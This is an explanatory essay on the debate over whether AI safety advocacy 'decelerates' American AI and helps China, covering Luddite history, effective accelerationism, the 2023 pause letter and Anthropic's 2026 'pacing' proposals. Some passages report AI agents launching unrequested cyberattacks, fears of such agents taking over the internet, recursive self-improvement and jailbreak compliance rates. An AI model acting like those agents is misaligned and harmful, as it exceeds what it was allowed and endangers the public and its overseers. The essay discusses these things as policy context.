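# AI safety as "deceleration": the debate and its bearing on US competition with China

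## What Luddite, decelerationist and accelerationist mean in the AI debate

AI safety advocates are people who want measures against catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their proposals range from rules that make companies disclose how they test their models to an international halt on building more capable ones. Critics call them decelerationists, doomers or Luddites, and many of those critics also say that slowing American AI gives China the lead. In this debate, an accelerationist is someone who thinks that faster AI development is good and that attempts to slow it do harm. A doomer is someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. Landau-Taylor (2025), a critic of the movement, writes in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that opponents coined the name "doomer" and that some of the people it describes have adopted it for want of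 a better one.

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was one in March 2023 but has long since ceased to be. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from thousands of specialised chips in data centers. Later developers can use distillation to copy much of a strong model's ability at a fraction of the cost. They send the model many questions, collect its answers and train a second model to imitate them.

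China entered the argument because its companies are the closest rivals to American ones in building frontier models, and because both governments see AI as a source of economic and military strength. A rule that binds only American developers might therefore change who leads without slowing the technology much.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who began breaking machines in March 1811. The attacks were most intense until 1813, and scattered outbreaks continued until 1816. The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, a mythical leader whose name they signed on threatening letters.

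The Luddites made specific demands, partly for the enforcement of rules that already existed. On 1 January 1812 the framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on knitting machines called frames, issued a declaration that is now in the Home Office papers and online at the Marxists Internet Archive as *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*. They promised to break frames that made "spurious articles", frames whose owners paid less than the agreed prices, and frames whose workers were not paid in coin, implying that they would spare the rest. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) traces the first attacks to two grievances. Employers were using wide frames to make cheap material, which they cut and sewed into shoddy stockings, and they were hiring "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. In Yorkshire the targets included the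 gig mill, a machine for raising the nap on woollen cloth that the law had prohibited since the reign of Edward VI.

The Luddites also petitioned, organised public protests and wrote to officials, as The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records. The government sent troops and made machine-breaking a capital crime. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

As a modern insult, "Luddite" refers to the machine-breaking but leaves out the reasons for it. During Microsoft's antitrust case in 1998, the company's lawyer typically described the Luddites as reactionaries who feared competition and smashed machines to stop progress, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites*. Binfield thinks it is a mistake ever to use the word as an epithet. He argues that the workers' main problems were high food prices and wartime trade restrictions that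 had closed export markets, and that they attacked machines because these were the easiest target. The attacks stopped after the government lifted the restrictions and used spies and soldiers against the workers, food became somewhat cheaper, and employers made some concessions on wages. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, makes a similar point about English machine-breakers from 1811 to 1830 generally, who tended to object more to machinery's effects on labour and society than to innovation itself.

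Some writers read the record differently. Kirkpatrick Sale's *Rebels against the Future* (1995) presents Luddism as a general resistance to technology, though Binfield recommends the book only with caution. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky, writing for Project Syndicate (2014), accepted that the Luddites were victims of a temporary squeeze between prices and wages but insisted that they blamed the machines themselves. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because a knitter could blame the wide frame for his poverty without objecting to the narrow one he worked on.

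### The Luddite Award

People who warn about AI were being called Luddites by 2015. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave an annual Luddite Award for what it considered the year's worst anti-technology ideas. The ten nominees for 2015 included states that banned red-light cameras, the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels, and "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. ITIF (2015) said that neo-Luddites now do damage with bad ideas instead of sledgehammers, by persuading policymakers and the public that innovation causes social problems.

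AI alarmists won the public vote for ITIF's Luddite Award with 27 percent. ITIF (2016) quoted its president, Robert Atkinson, who named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking but conceded that neither was personally a Luddite. He added that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk did. Atkinson objected that talk of doomsday frightens policymakers and the public, which reduces support for research and delays AI. On that reasoning, a person can be called a Luddite without asking anyone to slow down. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published in ACM Ubiquity, called the awards dumb and objected that not all innovation is good.

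### Effective accelerationism and "decel"

An accelerationist movement began in May 2022, when a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, who had worked in physics and at Google. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay, describes the name as a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and from which many AI safety advocates come.

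Two months later Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second also a pseudonym, set out the thinking in their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from physics. The universe, on their account, favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing energy, and life, intelligence and capitalism are successively better ways of doing it. They then borrow a result from evolutionary biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. As they state it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members:

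rate of change of average fitness ∝ variance in fitness

Selection improves a population faster when its members differ more. Jezos and bayeslord apply this to companies, products and cultures. They argue that regulation makes these more alike and so slows the improvement of civilisation.

This is an analogy, since Fisher's theorem concerns inherited traits, and it is weakest on the most heated question in the AI debate. Selection improves a population only if the population survives its failures. Safety advocates fear that humanity would not survive even one failure with a sufficiently capable AI, and the theorem has no bearing on whether they are right.

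"Decel", short for decelerationist, was in use before anyone had published a prominent call for a pause. In a recorded conversation with Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs technology start-ups, Verdon described pessimism about technology as a "decel psyop". The transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), is dated 3 March 2023. Verdon argued that people who want to control an industry need it to be slow and uniform, because fast and varied things escape control. He concluded that deceleration and the pursuit of control "are the same goal". That does not follow, because people may also want a slow industry for other reasons, such as fear of an accident. The word has carried an accusation about motives from early on, which is one reason the people it describes dislike it.

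The founders were sometimes less sweeping. Verdon granted in the same conversation that more variance brings more potential for harm as well as gain. Both founders have said they support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human welfare. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord calling it "valuable work" and adding that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

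### The pause letter

The word gained an obvious target when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, issued an open letter dated 22 March, nineteen days after that transcript. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not do so quickly. The institute has counted more than 31,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and, again, Musk.

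The request was narrower than its reputation suggests. The signatories wrote that they did not want "a pause on AI development in general", and they also asked for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm, and a way of tracking large pools of compute. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, added that products already on the market could stay there. It suggested defining the pause by compute, because the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is.

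The staff also addressed whether other countries would catch up. They replied that nobody wins by building systems that may be uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for anyone to catch up anyway. The point about timing holds only for a short pause, but the letter set six months as a minimum, and the staff acknowledged on the same page that the coordination they hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Their answer therefore didn't settle the objection about rivals, which has grown into the main argument against slowing down.

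People who were not accelerationists also disliked the letter. Thorburn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, describe how it exposed a quarrel between people who worry most about present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, and people who worry most about future systems escaping control. They think this two-camp picture is false, because opinions on a half-dozen separate questions don't divide along those lines. Many of the letter's sharpest critics wanted more regulation of AI companies, so they don't fit sensibly anywhere on a scale from fast to slow.

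### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen (2023) made the fullest moral case against deceleration in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". He argues that AI can prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so if it arrives later, some people die who would otherwise have lived, and whoever caused the delay is responsible.

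This is sound as an account of opportunity cost, and it applies to any useful technology. If a cure comes a year late, people die that year who could have been saved. Andreessen's extension of the point to "any deceleration" is harder to defend. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. The pause letter would have left existing medical software alone. It would still have done some harm, since researchers also use frontier models, but how much depends on which systems the pause delays and for how long, and Andreessen gives no estimate. He also does not weigh possible deaths from AI against the lives saved, and without both figures it is impossible to tell whether slowing AI would lead to more deaths or fewer.

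Andreessen counted a wide range of groups and ideas as opponents of technology. He wrote that growth had gone on for hundreds of years despite constant howling from "Communists and Luddites". The names he listed for a "demoralization campaign" against technology include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also named deceleration as an enemy, alongside de-growth and depopulation, and described it as a wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". His closing list of patron saints begins with the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord. He did not mention China, but he wrote that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals".

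In *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, a critic at 404 Media accused Andreessen of fighting a strawman and expected to be called a decel for saying so. Fortune made the same accusation but partly withdrew it, noting that a few people do see no good in the technology, such as Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who finds no positive use for generative AI. The insult has since become loose enough to be used against any side, and 404 Media applied it to Donald Trump in *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

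### Three things people mean by deceleration

People who use the label run together three positions that have different consequences for policy.

Some people oppose a technology and want less of it, or none, so a slower schedule would not satisfy them. Whittaker's view of generative AI comes close to this, as does the popular picture of the Luddites.

Others want frontier capabilities to grow more slowly. They worry about the next, more powerful model, and may be content with existing ones or even enthusiastic about them. The signatories of the pause letter looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had.

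Others want requirements that happen to take time, such as an audit before release or a published safety plan. For them the delay is a side effect. They would be pleased if a company could complete the audit in an afternoon, whereas someone who wants slower growth would gain nothing from an audit that quick. The pause letter also contains demands of this sort, which is partly why readers could interpret it in so many different ways.

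The groups that critics most often call decelerationist are spread across these positions:

- PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international halt to the training of more powerful models, which makes it the plainest case of wanting frontier capabilities to stop growing for a time.
- Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, builds frontier models itself and wants their capabilities to grow at a pace that safety work can match, a much milder version of the same wish.
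- Supporters of disclosure laws want developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, a requirement that takes staff time but sets no limit on what anyone may train.
- Opponents of data centers mostly object to what a building does to local electricity bills, water and air, so they resist the machinery in one place and may have no view about frontier models, even though they can end up slowing the supply of compute.

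The last group probably resembles the historical Luddites most, because its members object to particular machines for what they do to their own lives. Landau-Taylor lists several other factions that want to restrain AI, including Hollywood unions protecting jobs and moralists who dislike machine-made "slop", and reports that some doomers favour alliances of convenience with these factions while others denounce them as Luddites.

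## The case that AI safety advocacy slows the United States and helps China

The groups that critics call decelerationist want different things, but all face the accusation that they help China. The most prominent accusers are President Donald Trump, Vice President J.D. Vance, the investor David Sacks and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and still co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology.

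### The argument in steps

1. AI will decide which countries have economic and military power.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Safety measures cost American developers time.
4. Chinese developers will not bear the same cost.
5. American restraint therefore moves the lead to an authoritarian state.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The ecosystem is roughly the chips, data centers and models, and the companies that build on them. A foreign business that builds its products on American chips and models will probably stay with them, so an early leader gains customers and influence that are hard for a latecomer to take away.

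Sacks has repeatedly described China as close behind the United States in AI. In 2025 he said China was "three to six months" behind, PC Gamer reported. In June 2026 he estimated a longer US lead, of six to nine months, but still said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

The next month a Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see). "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He blamed bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Kimi K3 is good evidence that China is close but weak evidence about the reason, because no federal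 approval process existed yet to delay American developers.

The best-known statement about the harm safety measures could do is Vance's speech at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the other governments that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

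Huang complained in November 2025 that American states were considering rules that could add up to 50 new regulations, and predicted that "China is going to win the AI race", as Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reported. He softened the prediction the same day, saying China was "nanoseconds behind", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'* (2025). Sacks similarly warned against "an FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Neither man estimated the delay in months in these remarks, and it must differ enormously between a published safety plan and an approval process like the one for drugs.

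The claim that China will not restrict its own companies in the same way goes back at least to January 2025, when the success of R1, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, alarmed American investors. Trump had just rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quoted a post in which Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not." Fortune (2025) disputed the claim about China, which had recently adopted its own restrictions.

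As for why an authoritarian lead would be worse than an American one, Vance said in Paris that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He warned other countries that buying cheap technology from such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

Simple arithmetic connects the steps:

lead afterwards = lead now − American delay + Chinese delay

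If the American lead is six months, the low end of Sacks's 2026 estimate, a rule that delays only American developers by two months reduces it to four. If the rule delays Chinese developers equally, the lead stays at six months. One one-sided delay of that size would leave the United States ahead, but three would eliminate its lead, so the argument is much stronger if rules accumulate.

### The replies to the slowdown calls of September 2026

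On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The administration, which had mostly been arguing with campaigners, academics and one company, now had to explain why several frontier AI developers were wrong about their own models.

Trump replied the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) that he conceded "we can put guardrails" but attributed the warnings to "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was milder, accepting the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" so long as the country did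 not lose its edge over China, which he called a national security threat.

On 14 September Huang took a call from Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax" and said the pushback helped people who did not want AI to happen. He said these could be "political people" and that "it could also be China". The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that Huang agreed with the president. But Huang also praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over the risks, and said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

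Trump denied that there was much danger. Huang claimed only that a company can move quickly and still be careful, which could be true even if the danger is serious. Huang and Amodei disagree mainly about whether a company can do both.

### Slowing down without permission

On 13 September, Sacks wrote that if AI companies' unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he supported that decision, but the companies should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said the easiest way not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "for you to agree not to build it". Garekar quotes the post in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

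*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability. He thinks liability already gives them reason to be careful, because they could owe enormous damages if a model enabled a serious cyberattack. Sacks therefore accepts some burdens on American companies, even one that a Chinese rival might escape. He objects mainly to officials deciding in advance what a company may release.

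Amodei had already given the companies' side in his essay, writing that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough. A company that stops alone can lose customers and researchers to rivals who then build much the same model anyway, so the delay adds little safety. A joint slowdown would avoid this, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked for a waiver.

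Sacks is right that a company can do some things alone. In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its internal work, as Stanciuc notes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). But the companies' reply has the same logic as Sacks's argument about China. He thinks a country that slows down alone loses to those that don't, yet he gives little weight to the same problem among companies. The problem should be easier to solve among American companies, since the US government can bind all of them, while no government can bind both the United States and China.

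### Rules that grow

Some of the opposition to light rules is opposition to the heavier rules that might follow. The White House objected in the Action Plan that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a complaint about later rules as much as about the order itself. The worry is that once developers must publish safety plans, a legislature can require that an inspector approve them, and later let the inspector block a release. Each step looks small because the staff and legal powers from the previous one are already in place.

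Sacks applied this reasoning to taxes at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. California had proposed a one-time tax on billionaires, and he replied, "It's not a one time, it's a first time." On the same day he said he worried that the United States could lose the AI race if it had "1,200 different AI laws in the states". Bove reported both remarks in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (2026).

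He could point to some evidence for the pattern in AI. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. That goes far beyond disclosure, but it is still only a proposal, and federal policy had been moving the other way. Trump rescinded Biden's order within hours of taking office, and his own order of June 2026 let companies decide whether the government should review their new models.

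The lack of a safety law also did not protect developers from government intervention. That same June, as Garekar recounts, the administration banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law because it had no AI safety law.

### Rules that protect incumbents

Vance told the Paris summit that the people who demand regulation most aggressively are very often those who "already have an incumbent advantage in the market". When a huge company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. Earlier in the speech, in a complaint about foreign rules, he said that the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, makes smaller firms pay "endless legal compliance costs" or risk massive fines, and that some have blocked European users to avoid both.

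A fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends 50 percent. A large company might therefore welcome such a rule even if it did nothing for safety.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. On 14 October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to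 The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

The fixed-cost argument is sound for a rule that applies equally to all developers, but most of it does not apply to a law that exempts small ones. It is also hard to reconcile with what Trump wrote in September 2026. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in the same week. They cannot both be right about the same rules, because rules that bankrupted the leading companies could not also protect them from competitors.

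The parties' interests don't settle who is right. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 percent on the day of the phone call over concern that AI spending would slow, and Sacks invests in AI, but their arguments could still be correct, as could Anthropic's.

### Panic and pretext

"AI has become the new climate change," Sacks said in the June 2026 interview. He meant that people were using the threat of an imminent catastrophe to justify government intervention, with "very little evidence to support it". He called the mood "almost like a moral panic". His argument is a milder version of Verdon's claim that deceleration and the pursuit of control are the same goal.

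Sacks thinks public pessimism about AI is itself a handicap for the United States. At Davos he cited a Stanford report in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent of Americans. A pessimistic public is more likely to vote for restrictions, so the gap matters politically, but it doesn't show which public is right about the technology. Sacks conceded in June that Anthropic's Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon", and he has said he wants to address risks "in a targeted way". He objects more to broad controls than to the idea that AI can be dangerous.

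Others suspect that China encourages fear of AI. Lilla Nora Kiss, a senior fellow at the National Association of Scholars, argued this in a Washington Times opinion piece. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a forum on the existential threat from AI, with two speakers from Chinese institutions. Kiss found it "difficult to ignore" that those institutions kept accelerating AI while Chinese experts warned American policymakers against it.

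The Chinese experts may instead believe what they say but live in a country that is unwilling to stop alone. Kiss's reasoning would make Amodei equally suspect, since he also warns about AI while running a company that builds it.

### The cost of delay and the value of winning

Andreessen argued that slowing AI development leads to deaths. The administration talks more about growth. In Paris, Vance compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said this new industrial revolution "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators" from taking risks. Growth also matters for the race with China, because revenue pays for the next generation of chips and models.

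According to Kiss, American data center employment rose from 306,000 in 2016 to 501,000 in 2023, and counties that get their first large data center see private employment rise by 4 to 5 percent over five to six years. The moratorium on building data centers that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed would put those gains at risk, while a safety test before a model's release would have little effect on them.

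Trump also said in Ireland that winning would help to address the risks. This is partly true, because a country with the best AI can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own software before an adversary attacks them, and has more say over the standards that others adopt. But winning mostly protects against misuse by a rival. If developers lose control of a model, it is dangerous whichever country they live in. Trump says that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world", and his case for winning depends on his being right about that.

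In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says that winning the AI race could mean reaching superintelligence first or making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, since people downloaded China's Qwen models three billion times in six months. He argues that Amodei's plan would widen that lead because it calls for an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, and nobody can withdraw a model that others have already copied.

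### The disagreement over chips

People who agree that domestic AI rules help China can still disagree sharply about whether to sell it chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the software company Scale AI, responded to DeepSeek in January 2025 by urging the United States to "race faster" and to "tighten export controls on chips". The White House included stronger enforcement of those controls in its Action Plan. China needs compute to train frontier models, so on this view withholding chips delays China further.

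Huang draws the opposite conclusion. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Warns U.S. Is 'Nanoseconds Away' From Losing The AI Race* reports that he counts the ban on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China among the policies that will cause the United States to lose its lead. He wants developers everywhere to depend on American technology, and China is also a lucrative market for his company.

Sacks calls his position "pro-export". He welcomed the end of a Biden rule that limited chip sales abroad, and said that "diffusion of our technology should be a good word", as Wccftech reported. That rule covered many countries, so opposing it does not commit him to selling China the best chips. But anyone who thinks every month counts should care as much about chip sales that might speed up China as about rules that might slow down the United States.

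### The facts the argument needs

Even someone who shares all of the administration's goals would need several factual claims to be true before concluding that safety advocacy helps China:

- The American lead is only a matter of months, and losing it would do lasting economic or military damage.
- The rules that safety advocates actually propose would delay frontier models by a large fraction of that lead, either individually or as they accumulate.
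- China would not slow down as well, whether out of its own fears or under an agreement.
- Chinese developers could keep up their pace without new American models to copy. If they rely heavily on distillation, an American delay would slow them too.
- The extra time would do little to prevent a catastrophe, or the risk of one is so small that a few months' lead over China is worth more.

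## The case for slowing down while keeping a lead over China

Many people whom critics call decelerationists agree with the Trump administration that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. They want the United States to stay ahead and use part of its lead for safety, giving developers more time on each new model than they would have if China had caught up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the best-known statement of this view.

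Amodei complains that his warnings bring accusations of "doomerism", though he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Andreessen uses losses of this kind to argue against any delay, whereas Amodei thinks some delay is justified despite them. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to present slowing down as a way to go faster.

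Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and wants to stay at least three months ahead. Its developers can then afford to take six extra months:

time for safety = lead now + Chinese delay − lead to keep

If they need longer, the United States has to hold China back, persuade it to slow down too, or accept a smaller lead. This is why people who want to slow American AI often firmly support export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. If the controls set China back by a month, American developers can take a month longer. As Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

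### From export controls to pacing

Anthropic's leaders argued for keeping China behind well before they argued for slowing down. After DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, Amodei wrote in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls had become "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". In June 2025 Jack Clark testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless the technology was also safe.

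Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May, ties the two goals together and describes two possible futures. In the better one, the United States closes loopholes in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, which Anthropic thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the worse one, China uses American compute to catch up with or overtake the United States.

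Anthropic expects a longer American lead to make AI safer. If Chinese models are level with American ones, it argues, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release new models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to pass rules that might put their countries behind. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It cites the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison.

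American frontier companies also face close rivals at home. They are usually closer in capability to one another than to any Chinese company, so even with a two-year US lead over China, Anthropic would be under pressure from OpenAI and Google. American developers could use that lead to slow down only if they agreed to do so together.

Anthropic moved towards that conclusion in June 2026. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It also disclosed then that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that transparency laws, export controls and data on jobs were "not enough", though they had "felt like all that was possible". He thought the hacking ability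 of Anthropic's Mythos model had made the dangers undeniable.

### The petition

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

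The petition is harder to dismiss than earlier warnings from academics and campaigners, because the signatories build the models and had reason to expect a slowdown to cost their employers money. It also had some support from at least one of those employers. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

The signatories asked for a means of slowing down rather than an immediate slowdown. They put more weight on international agreement than Amodei does, and someone could sign without believing that the United States must stay ahead. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, compared the expected acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

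### We Must Pace the Frontier

In his 12 September essay, Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing, but not halting, the growth of model capabilities so that companies have time to make each model safe and outside evaluators have time to check it.

He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

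That argument is persuasive about laboratory research but less so about institutions. The 2023 letter also called for regulators and outside audits, which take years to set up. If governments had started setting them up then, Amodei might not have needed to ask for much the same things in 2026.

Amodei gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models now do more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is a serious security incident that summer, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

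His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
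- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. The United States keeps its export controls in the meantime.

The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because a company will not hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its competitors are doing the same. Anthropic committed to admitting them at once. The same day, Altman replied that OpenAI would too (post quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, supported the essay more cautiously (Goertzel 2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*).

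### Five principles and a delay

Amodei outlined legislation for the plan on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not.

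He wants a federal law with at least five elements, several of which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
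4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. The law paces the frontier itself, by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. If each generation of models took four months to help build the next, a two-month wait would stretch that cycle to as much as six months, or somewhat less if people and older models made progress during the wait. The rule is meant to slow the feedback loop that worries Amodei, and companies could still sell the new model while they wait.

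Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure to avoid what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

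Anthropic had meanwhile delayed its next model's pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's delay in September had followed a security failure.

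The company intends to use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so better security protects the American lead as well as the public. A delay spent on security may therefore reduce that lead by less than the length of the delay.

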